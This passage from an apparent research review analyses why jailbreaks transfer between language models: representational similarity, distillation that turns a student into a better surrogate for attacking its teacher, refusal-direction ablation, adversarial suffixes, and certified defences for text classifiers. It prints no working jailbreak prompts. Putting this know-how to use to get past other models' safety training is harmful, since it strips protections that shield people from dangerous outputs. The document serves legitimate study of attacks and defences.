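Huh and colleagues devised their version of the measure to test the much broader *platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the shadows correspond to the training data.

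They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also show how convergence could happen in an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur together from pairs drawn at random. Its representation $f$ then approaches

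$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$, the quantity that Yuan and colleagues calculated (without the logarithm) for words and labels. If two things occur together four times as often as they would by chance, it is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one caption. Two captions then occur together exactly as often as the two matching pictures do, so a network trained on captions and one trained on pictures end up with the same dot products.

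Real captions leave out information, and Huh and colleagues accept that the derivation doesn't strictly cover such cases. One of their reviewers asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". This difference between what images and text can convey is less of a problem when comparing two language models, because both learn from text.

The evidence that models develop similar internal representations is mixed. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also agreed more closely with vision models about which items in a set of captioned pictures were neighbours. But this agreement reached only 0.16, meaning the models shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates weak alignment or strong alignment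 obscured by noise.

### Objections to convergence

Gröger and colleagues found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measure it. Many similarity measures give unrelated representations a score above zero, and the score rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so they can score as more similar even when they aren't.

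To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model so that they no longer matched those in the other, and recalculated the score many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.50 with $\tau = 0.40$ becomes 0.17. When they report the best match between layers, they repeat the same search after shuffling, so that $\tau$ accounts for the search.

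After the correction, the correlation between language models' ability and their similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with a common form of CKA, which compares all the items at once. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations are becoming more similar in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart the items are. Their objection therefore largely doesn't apply to the measure that Angell and colleagues use, especially since Angell and colleagues compare models at one fixed depth and don't search for the best pair of layers.

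Architecture may explain some of the similarity too. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had more similar representations (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), though this doesn't show that untrained models would place the same inputs near each other. The paper also argues that language models can represent their inputs similarly and still reason differently. If so, two models might represent a harmful request in much the same way, but one might answer it and the other refuse.

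*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about. One model might place a bread recipe next to a soup recipe because both are about cooking, while another might do so because both are numbered lists. The similarity score wouldn't reflect this difference, but a jailbreak that exploited the second model's handling of lists might fail on the first.

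Angell and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that some pairs of models are more similar than others and that those pairs share more jailbreaks, not that models in general converge. If the platonic hypothesis is also true, jailbreaks should transfer more easily as models improve. The low transfer rates to GPT-5 don't fit that prediction, but better safety training and filters could easily hide such a trend.

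### Twenty models and 10,329 texts

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 existing jailbreak strategies to make 10,329 adversarial texts, and collected ten responses to each text from every model, about two million in total. Any model could be the surrogate for any of the other 19, which gave 380 ordered surrogate-target pairs.

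The experiment used existing texts that had not been prepared on the surrogate in each pair. It therefore tests whether two models are vulnerable to the same texts, which is slightly different from testing whether an attack prepared on one will work on the other model.

For each pair, the researchers measured how well a text's strength on the surrogate (its mean score) predicted its success on the target, defined as at least one response scoring 0.5 or more. They used the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen text that succeeds on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen text that fails, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

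For example, suppose two texts succeed on the target and have strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 on the surrogate, while three texts fail and have strengths of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The successful text has the higher surrogate strength in all but one of them (0.3 against 0.5), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Similarity is the same in both directions, so Angell and colleagues averaged the two AUROC values for each pair of models, giving 190 results. Strength on the surrogate tended to be a better predictor when the models were more similar. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones.

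The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, so this result is based on 15 pairs, and in four of those both models belong to the same family.

In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. Model family is an obvious candidate. Angell said that models in the same family were more similar, which would be expected if they learned from the same data or from one another. They may also have had similar safety training, which could give them the same weaknesses regardless of their representations. A clear correlation among just the 133 pairs, out of 190, that combine models from different families would be better evidence for the hypothesis than the overall correlation.

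### What the correlation leaves open

AUROC measures how well a text's strength on the surrogate predicts whether it transfers, not how often texts transfer. If a target answers only 1% of the texts, and these are the strongest 1% on the surrogate, AUROC is 1 even though 99% of the texts failed. Some texts fail on every model, such as requests so heavily disguised that no model can understand them. Including many of these would raise AUROC for similar and dissimilar pairs of models alike, which may be one reason some dissimilar pairs had high AUROC.

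Another problem is that a symmetric measure of similarity can't explain why transfer is sometimes much easier in one direction than the other, as it was between LSTMs and BERT-type classifiers. Averaging the two directions hides this difference.

The dissimilar pairs with high AUROC suggest that transfer doesn't require similar representations, and a small example shows why. Suppose a network represents three prompts as $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The first prompt's nearest neighbour is the second. Another network multiplies the first coordinate by three, which puts the prompts at $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and divides the matching output weight by three. The first prompt's nearest neighbour is now the third, but the two networks still give the same output for every text, so any text attack that works on one works on the other.

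Similarity probably isn't sufficient either. A listener at Angell's talk suggested comparing a Llama model before and after it learned to refuse. The two versions would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but argued that using harmless prompts made the test harder and the correlation more impressive. All 20 models in the study had undergone safety training, so the sample contained no such pair.

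Meade and colleagues' models would be a good test. Several started from the same Llama 2 base but differed greatly in how easy they were to attack. If their representations turned out to be very similar, safety training would have to explain most of the difference.

### Distillation as a causal test

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They used *distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They trained the student on the teacher's answers to harmless instructions. They also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, because training on harmless answers alone would have destroyed its safeguards. The training data contained none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

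The student then served as the surrogate and the teacher as the target. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the number of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours that the two models shared rose from about 44 to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs, where Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B taught Llama 3.2 3B.

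Transfer rose in all three pairs, whatever strength the researchers required on the surrogate. Angell called the increase for the ready-made texts "a little bit marginal", though it was larger for the biggest pair. Texts the researchers prepared on the distilled student also transferred better than those prepared on the original student, again with larger gains for bigger models. Three pairs are too few to tell whether the larger gains came from the size of the student, the size of the teacher or the larger rise in similarity.

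Papernot, Jha and colleagues also trained a surrogate on a target's outputs, but that surrogate learned labels for the task they wanted to attack. Here the student learned only from harmless conversations, so an attacker could improve a surrogate without sending the target anything suspicious.

### What else distillation changes

The result for the ready-made texts is weaker than it looks. Distillation changed neither the texts nor the teacher, so each text's success on the teacher must have stayed the same, apart from random variation between responses. The measure averages that success over the texts that are strong on the student, so distillation could raise the average only by changing which texts were strong on the student.

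Suppose 100 texts are strong on the student before distillation. Forty of them use a trick that never works on the teacher, and the other 60 have an average success of 0.5 there, so the measured transfer is 0.3. If the student learns to resist the trick during distillation, only the other 60 texts are still strong on it, and the measured transfer rises to 0.5 even though no text works better on the teacher.

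One of the 33 jailbreak strategies had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B but was much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was distilled on Llama's harmless answers, it also began to refuse texts that used this strategy. Qwen's responses had become a better predictor of which jailbreaks would work on Llama, which would help an attacker choose among existing ones. But distillation had also changed Qwen's refusals, so the models' representations weren't the only thing that became more alike.

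The texts prepared on the student are better evidence, because distillation could change the texts. But a student that imitates its teacher's answers picks up the teacher's style, typical openings and choice of content along with any change in its representations. If the student's replies now begin like the teacher's, a search for text that produces agreeable replies, such as GCG, may find text that works on both models. Similar output behaviour would then explain the result as well as similar representations would.

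The timing doesn't show whether similarity causes transfer. Similarity rose sharply at the start of training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. The mismatch would also be expected if similarity were a side effect of learning to imitate the teacher.

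Training the student on a third model's answers would show whether the teacher's answers matter or whether any extra training of this kind makes a better surrogate. Distillation within a family would also be a useful comparison, because Angell and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on similarity. If transfer still rose, something other than similarity must have caused it. The most direct test would be to train a student to match the teacher's neighbours without changing the student's own answers.

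The abstract of the conference version, published as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), described jailbreak transfer as a consequence of aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". The distillation experiment shows that imitating a model's harmless answers produces a better surrogate for attacking it, but this doesn't establish the abstract's claim. Meade and colleagues' results suggest that safety training has a large effect on whether an attack transfers at all.

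### Other evidence on similarity

Gupta and colleagues also link some transfer to aligned representations, but by "aligned" they mean that the representations have matching coordinates. Two models' coordinates can differ even if every input has the same neighbours in both models.

Studies of text attacks on several model families test this explanation indirectly. If similarity drives transfer, and models in the same family are more similar, texts should transfer better within a family. Hofer and colleagues' suffixes did transfer better within a family, but JailBound's adjustments helped about as much outside the surrogate's family as within it. Lian and colleagues' texts transferred to Vicuna 13B better from Mistral 7B than from Vicuna 7B. None of these studies reports how similar its models are, so the exceptions could involve models from different families that happen to be similar.

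A single score for two models also can't show which texts will transfer between them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether specific features of a model's activations explain which texts transfer, and tests those features by intervening on them.

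## What a transferred text does inside the target

When the target is an open model, researchers can study why one text works and another doesn't by comparing the model's activations on both. Most of these studies concern jailbreaks. They measure how far a text moves the model's activations along its *refusal direction*, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

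### Deriving the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded its activations at the tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction, just before the reply. For a given layer and token position, the candidate direction is

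$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\mathbf{x}(t) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}\mathbf{x}(t),$$

where $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ is the harmless set and $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the activation on prompt $t$.

Averaging evens out the differences between individual prompts, such as their topics, and the subtraction removes whatever the two sets share. But any consistent difference between the sets remains, including a difference in writing style between their source datasets. Arditi and colleagues therefore calculated a candidate for every layer and position, and used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

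Two interventions show that the chosen direction affects behaviour. When the researchers removed each activation's component along $\mathbf{r}$, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations on harmless instructions, the models refused those too. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues caution that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the vector does. The vector might represent "harm" or "danger", or it might have no simple interpretation.

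Each model has its own refusal direction in its own activation space, so a jailbreak that transfers must work against a direction the attacker has never seen.

### Push and orthogonal shift

Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions and averaged $(5, 5)$ on harmful prompts and $(2, 1)$ on harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference, $\mathbf{r} = (3, 4)$. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$. An activation's component along the refusal direction is its dot product with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which is 7 for the average harmful prompt and 2 for the average harmless one.

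The next example uses a harmful request with activation $(4, 6)$ and three invented texts that an attacker might add to it. A text's *push* is how much it reduces the activation's component along the refusal direction, and its *orthogonal shift* is how far it moves the activation at right angles to that direction.

| Added text | New activation | Component along refusal | Push | Orthogonal shift |
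|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 6) | 7.2 | – | – |
| A | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 5 | 0 |
| B | (8, 3) | 7.2 | 0 | 5 |
| C | (5, −1) | 2.2 | 5 | 5 |

Text A moves the activation directly against the refusal direction and leaves it about where a harmless prompt would be, so the model would probably answer. Text B moves the activation just as far but doesn't change its refusal component, perhaps because it changes only the topic or the language, so the model would probably still refuse. Text C moves the activation both against the refusal direction and in a direction that doesn't affect the refusal component.

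Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the orthogonal shift combines the changes in all but one of them. Very little of a random change would lie along any one direction, as with the random rotations in Gupta and colleagues' derivation. So almost any added text will cause some orthogonal shift, but a large push is unlikely to happen by chance.

Arditi and colleagues looked for such a push in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They gave the model 128 harmful requests without a suffix, with a working adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The random suffixes left the activations strongly aligned with the refusal direction, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless instructions. They then examined the eight attention heads (the parts of the model that draw information from earlier tokens) that contributed most to the refusal direction.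 With the adversarial suffix, these heads attended less to the request and more to the suffix, and contributed less to refusal. This evidence comes from one suffix on one small model.

### Predicting which suffixes carry over

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, first posted in October 2025. For each of four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B), they used GCG to prepare 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it wasn't prepared for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the responses, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

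Most of this data concerns suffixes that carry over from one request to another on the same model, which the paper also calls transfer. Only a small part concerns transfer between models.

For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict the log-odds that a suffix works on a request. The predictors were the push, the orthogonal shift and the request's component along the refusal direction before the suffix is added. They also included a separate adjustment for each request and each suffix, because some requests are easy to jailbreak and some suffixes work on many requests. Each coefficient in the table gives the change in log-odds when its predictor rises by one standard deviation.

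| Predictor | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's initial refusal component | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by the predictors | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna. For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, the published coefficients imply that one more standard deviation of push raises the chance of success from about 3% to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the chance rises only from 0.14% to 0.41%. (All the coefficients in the table are statistically significant except Llama 3.2's −0.18, but with 990,000 observations even tiny effects can be.)

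The orthogonal shift seemed to matter more when the researchers tested it alone. On Llama 2, its coefficient was 2.54 in that test but −0.28 when the regression also included the push. Suffixes that produce a large push also tend to produce a large orthogonal shift, so most of the shift's apparent effect on Llama 2 probably came from the push.

It is not very surprising that the push predicts success, because removing the refusal component by hand also stops a model from refusing. The result supports an account of how successful suffixes work, but it doesn't explain why a suffix prepared for one request or model also produces a push on another.

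### Vicuna, Llama 3.2 and Qwen

On Vicuna, the request's initial refusal component mattered more than the push. Ball and colleagues found that this component varied more between requests on Vicuna than on the other models, and suggest this variation could be why Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any suffix.

The regression may exaggerate the exception. The paper's charts omit requests that a model answers without a suffix, but the regressions must include them, because 990,000 combinations is the total for all 100 requests. Some of Vicuna's recorded successes therefore needed no suffix, and they probably involved requests with low initial components. Rerunning the regression without these requests would show how much of the effect remains.

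For Qwen and Llama 2, the initial component had no significant effect by itself but a clear negative one once the regression included the push. This is partly because the push is defined as the initial component minus the final one, so if two requests get the same push, the one that starts higher also ends higher. With a push of 5, a request that starts at 7.2 ends at 2.2, while one that starts at 9.2 ends at 4.2 and is more likely to be refused.

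The tests between models covered only Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes prepared on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than Qwen suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the push again predicted success (coefficient 1.34), but the initial refusal component mattered almost as much (−1.26). From Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few suffixes worked that no predictor was significant. The evidence that the push predicts transfer between models therefore comes from one pair of models in one direction.

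Ball and colleagues describe the asymmetry as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. Goodfellow and colleagues' defended digit classifier was likewise the better surrogate. But when each of the four models was attacked with its own suffixes, Qwen was the easiest to attack and Llama 3.2 was the hardest. The difference between the targets could therefore explain the asymmetry even if the two models were equally good surrogates. Testing both sets of suffixes on a third model would help distinguish between these explanations.

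### Small effects of the interventions

Ball and colleagues tested whether changing the push or the initial component would change the success rate, which a correlation alone can't show. They first reworded the requests. Versions with a higher refusal component were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Squared, these mean that changes in the component account for about 0.6% and 3% of the variation in success. Some of the rewordings also added a hypothetical framing, which could affect the response in other ways.

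They then prepared new suffixes on Llama 3.2, meant to produce either a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. The best success rates rose from 1.38% to 2.14% for the push and from 1.45% to 2.65% for the orthogonal shift. These are large relative gains, but the second reflects only 53 successes, compared with 29 without the change. Both figures are also the best of six settings, and some of the others did worse than the ordinary attack.

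Both experiments support the predicted direction of the effects, but neither tested transfer to another model. The effects were small, which suggests that the large regression coefficients don't measure how much an attacker could gain by controlling the push.

### More than one refusal direction

The push measures movement against only one direction, and later research has found others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They required that adding a direction make the model refuse more, and that removing it stop refusals while leaving harmless replies alone. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found whole *cones* of directions with these properties. A cone contains every combination

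$$\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \dots + \lambda_N\mathbf{b}_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

of $N$ perpendicular basis directions, apart from zero. With two basis directions, it is a quarter of a plane.

Removing one direction can change another's effect even when the two are perpendicular, because later layers combine them non-linearly. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that are unaffected by removing the others. They found several and concluded that refusal depends on more than one mechanism.

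This makes the orthogonal shift harder to interpret. In the two-dimensional example, text B moved the activation by $(4, -3)$, at right angles to the measured refusal direction. If the model had a second refusal direction at $(-0.8, 0.6)$, text B would have pushed directly against it, but Ball and colleagues' measure would have recorded no push. Some of the orthogonal shift's effect on Qwen and Llama 3.2 may come from movement against unmeasured refusal directions.

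*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests and replies to incomplete questions. On Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

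When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in categories such as incomplete questions or tasks beyond their abilities. A single safety direction may therefore adequately summarize refusal of Ball and colleagues' requests, which were all harmful, even though it doesn't cover refusal in general.

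The refusal direction doesn't fully determine whether a model refuses harmful requests. After Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama 2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. Their further tests suggest the content of the system prompt doesn't explain the whole difference.

A model may also recognise that a request is harmful separately from deciding to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that, at the end of the instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, while at the tokens after it they cluster by whether the model refuses. Deleting those later tokens lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9% on the same instructions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages that reviews this research, describes the finding as evidence that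 a model can still recognise harm when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

A transferred text could therefore work in at least two ways, by making the target represent the request as harmless or by stopping the target from refusing a request it still represents as harmful. The push doesn't clearly distinguish them. Ball and colleagues describe the refusal direction as capturing the model's representation of harmfulness, but Arditi and colleagues chose it for its effect on refusal. Measuring both directions at both positions would show whether a particular text changes the target's representation of harmfulness or its refusal.

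### Similarity between requests

An attacker might expect a suffix prepared for one request to work best on other requests with a similar meaning. Ball and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between each pair of requests, once with the attacked model's own activations and once with a separate sentence encoder. (This compares two requests, whereas mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity compares two models.)

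Similar requests shared slightly more working suffixes, but similarity explained little of the variance in success. The regression's *fixed effects*, the part of its prediction that comes from measured similarity, explained at most 4.8%, on Qwen with its own activations. With the separate encoder, they explained no more than 0.6% on any model. On Qwen, similarity and the regression's adjustments for individual requests and suffixes together explained about 63%, so the attacker's choice of request and suffix mattered far more than how closely the two requests resembled each other.

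All 100 requests were harmful questions from one benchmark, which probably limited how much their similarity could vary. The result shows that similarity is a poor guide within such a set, but it might be a better guide across more varied prompts.

### The coherence-convergence theorem

Meaning has a much larger role in the theory behind the Semantic Representation Attack, the method with the high transfer rates to Vicuna 13B. Its developers argue that *coherent* text helps an attack transfer between models, while gibberish tends to exploit quirks of the surrogate. They measure coherence by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily.

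Lian and colleagues begin with a theorem about a single model. Suppose a request, an added text and one compliant response together form a sequence with perplexity below a threshold $\tau$. The theorem gives a minimum probability for another response with the same meaning, and this minimum is larger when the two responses are closer. They conclude that a coherent text makes a range of equivalent responses likely. In their view, safety training covers only a limited set of meanings, and a coherent text can lead the model outside it.

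The theorem assumes much of what it is supposed to explain. Its condition covers the compliant response as well as the prompt, so it applies only if that response is already reasonably predictable. Write $c$ for everything before the response $y_1$, and $n$ for the total number of tokens. The condition is then equivalent to

$$P(y_1 \mid c) > \frac{\tau^{-n}}{P(c)}.$$

A more predictable prompt makes $P(c)$ larger, which lowers the guaranteed probability of the response. The threshold applies to the average over the whole sequence, so a very predictable prompt can offset a very unlikely response. With $\tau = 10$, a 30-token prompt and a 10-token response, the guaranteed probability is $10^{-10}$ if each prompt token has probability 0.1, but only about $10^{-19}$ if each has probability 0.2.

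The distance between the responses isn't a distance in meaning either. Lian and colleagues define it as

$$D = \log\frac{P(\hat{y}_1 \mid c)}{P(\hat{y}_2 \mid c)},$$

where $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ are the two responses cut to the length of the shorter one. Rearranging gives $P(\hat{y}_2 \mid c) = P(\hat{y}_1 \mid c)\,e^{-D}$. If the second response is almost as probable as the first, it is also probable, which is true of any two responses whatever they mean. Lian and colleagues expect equivalent responses to have a small $D$, but the proof doesn't establish this. An aligned model may strongly prefer one wording to another that means the same.

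The proof's last steps also contain an error. If the first response has a probability above $\delta$, the second has a probability above $\delta e^{-D}$. Leaving aside a small constant, the proof replaces this bound with $\delta/(1 + D)$ and then drops the 1, leaving $\delta/D$. Suppose the first response has probability 0.010, the second has probability about 0.009, $\delta$ is 0.0099 and $D$ is 0.1. The printed theorem would then guarantee that the second probability is above 0.099. The stated justification is that the change preserves the order of different responses, but that does not make the lower bound correct.

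### The cross-model bound

The 2026 paper adds a theorem about transfer. It considers two models trained on data that approximates natural language, and a prompt with perplexity below $\tau$. It states that the models' probabilities of giving a response with a particular meaning differ by at most

$$\epsilon(\tau) + \delta(P_S, P_T).$$

The first term allows for less natural prompts and can't decrease as $\tau$ rises. The second is a fixed difference between the surrogate $P_S$ and the target $P_T$. Lian and colleagues say this guarantees robust transfer for coherent prompts.

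The bound holds by definition. In the proof, $\delta(P_S, P_T)$ is the largest difference between the models on perfectly natural prompts, and $\epsilon(\tau)$ is the largest difference on any prompt below the threshold, minus $\delta(P_S, P_T)$. Their sum is the largest difference on any allowed prompt, so the difference on a particular allowed prompt can't exceed it. The theorem gives no value for the sum, and the proof allows it to be close to 1, the largest difference possible.

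For some pairs of models, the bound must be close to 1. In Lian and colleagues' tests, Guanaco 7B and Vicuna 13B differed by about 95 percentage points in how often they answered unaltered harmful requests. If those requests count as natural language, the models' probabilities of complying must differ by about 0.95 on at least one of them. Most of the texts prepared on Guanaco still worked on Vicuna 13B, so a small bound can't explain their success.

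The assumption about training data also leaves out safety training. Two models may have learned similar distributions of ordinary language from pretraining, but developers then deliberately change how each one responds to harmful requests, and a jailbreak depends on those responses.

Low perplexity therefore can't guarantee transfer. For example, a plainly worded harmful request is coherent, but most aligned models refuse it. Coherence isn't necessary either, since Ball and colleagues' nonsensical suffixes sometimes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. It could still make transfer more likely, because many models have learned what a fluent phrase means, while the effect of a gibberish string may depend on one model's tokenizer and training. That empirical claim is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it.

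### Similarity and coherence

The weak effect of similarity between requests doesn't contradict this claim. Similarity compares the request a text was prepared for with the request it is used on, while coherence describes the added text and how naturally it fits with the request. A fluent sentence could therefore work on two unrelated requests.

Neither study tests the other's claim. Ball and colleagues' suffixes all came from GCG, so they varied too little in coherence to show much about its effect on success. Lian and colleagues' method prepares a text for each request and transfers it to other models with that same request, so it can't show whether similarity between requests matters. Both results could be correct, since coherent texts may transfer better between models even if similarity between requests makes little difference.

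The published comparisons can't show whether coherence makes the Semantic Representation Attack transfer, because the choice of surrogate and a general weakness in Vicuna could also explain much of its success. Giving this attack and GCG equal computing time also doesn't ensure that both tested the same number of candidates or fitted the surrogate equally well.

A better experiment would use one attack in two versions, only one of them restricted to fluent text. Both versions would aim for the same responses, use texts of the same length and test the same number of candidates. The experimenter would then compare texts that worked equally well on the surrogate, so that a stronger attack couldn't explain a difference on the target. Using every model in a varied group as both surrogate and target would separate the effect of coherence from that of a good surrogate or a weak target.

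Each target would also need three baselines: the unaltered requests, fluent additions chosen without using any model's responses, and random strings of the same length. If these fluent additions worked nearly as well as the prepared ones, the target's weakness would explain most of the success. If the prepared fluent texts had a higher ΔASR than the prepared non-fluent ones across most pairs of models, coherence would be the likely cause.

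Measuring how strongly each text pushes against an open target's refusal direction would connect the two lines of research. Fluent texts might transfer better because they push against this direction more consistently across models. If they transferred better without a larger push, they would have to work in some other way, perhaps through another refusal direction or by changing how the target interprets the request.

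## What reduces transfer

Nobody can stop an attacker from preparing texts on their own copy of an open model, so defences against transfer have to be built into the target model or into checks around it.

### Training classifiers on substitutions

For text classifiers, a common remedy is adversarial training on rewrites that fool the model, each with its original label. The developer looks for the weights $\theta$ that achieve

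$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of allowed rewrites of $x$ and $J$ is the cost. A search such as TextFooler's approximates the inner maximum. Data augmentation is cheaper because it adds altered texts without searching for the worst ones. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reports that both methods improve accuracy on adversarial examples.

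Neither method guarantees anything about rewrites that the model didn't see in training. The film review from the TextFooler example has about 900 billion possible versions, and a search tries only a tiny fraction of them. Some rewrites also change the correct label, so a developer who trains on them without checking the labels may teach the classifier to ignore real differences in meaning.

### A proof that covers every allowed synonym

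*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) replaces the search with a proof. Its method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a lower and an upper bound for every number inside the network, given all the substitutions the attacker may make. The bounds for one layer determine the bounds for the next, up to the output. If even the worst output within the bounds gives the correct label, no allowed substitutions can change that label.

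Take the review "A wonderful cast and a moving ending rescue a slight plot" again, with a new invented classifier. It represents each word by two numbers and adds these up over the whole review to get totals $a$ and $b$. It then computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ b-1.8), \qquad z = h_1 - h_2,$$

and labels the review positive if $z$ is above zero. The attacker may replace "wonderful" and "moving" with the synonyms in the table.

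| Position | Allowed words | Range of first number | Range of second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | wonderful (2.0, 0.2), marvellous (1.8, 0.1), wondrous (1.5, 0.3), terrific (1.4, 0.5) | 1.4 to 2.0 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| moving | moving (1.2, 0.3), stirring (1.1, 0.2), affecting (0.8, 0.4), touching (0.9, 0.6) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| all other words | no changes allowed | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | | $a$: 2.5 to 3.5 | $b$: 1.2 to 2.0 |

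The smallest possible $h_1$ is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5, and the largest possible $h_2$ is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2. So $z$ is at least 0.3, and the review stays positive under all 16 combinations. The calculation would take about as long with 900 billion combinations. The proof holds for any surrogate the attacker uses, because it covers every rewrite in the allowed set.

The true minimum is 0.4, for "terrific" and "touching". The bound is lower because it combines the first number of "affecting" with the second number of "touching", and no single word has both. *Achieving Verified Robustness* reduces this gap at the input by replacing the independent ranges with a simplex whose corners are the allowed replacements. But the gap still grows from layer to layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that the bounds become too loose to use with BERT.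 In smaller networks, training can tighten the bounds by minimising the worst-case loss they allow.

The proof covers only substitutions from the synonym list. Suppose the attacker may also use "poignant", with numbers (0.5, 0.7). "A terrific cast and a poignant ending" then gives $z = -0.2$, and the label changes. The proof also doesn't cover free paraphrases such as "The plot is thin, but the actors and the last scene make up for it", which change the positions of words as well as the words themselves. To cover paraphrases, a developer would need a precise definition of which texts have the same meaning, and the available similarity scores don't provide one. Errors in the list also carry over into the proof. If the list treats "hardly" and "just" as synonyms, the proof guarantees that the classifier will give opposite opinions the same label.

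### Certificates from random changes

*Randomized smoothing* runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote, so it doesn't need to calculate bounds through the network. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a certificate that works with any model, regardless of its structure, whereas the interval methods it covers don't apply to models that split text into characters or pieces of words.

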